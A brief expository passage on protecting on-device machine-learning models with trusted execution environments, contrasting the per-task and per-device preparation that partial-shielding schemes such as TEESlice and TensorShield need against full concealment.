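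Partial shielding requires preparation that full concealment does not. TEESlice needs new slices for each task, and TensorShield needs a simulated attack on each model and a timing run on each type of device. The timing run took Sun and colleagues 23 minutes on the HiKey960, which is trivial for one device but adds up for an app that supports hundreds of phone models.
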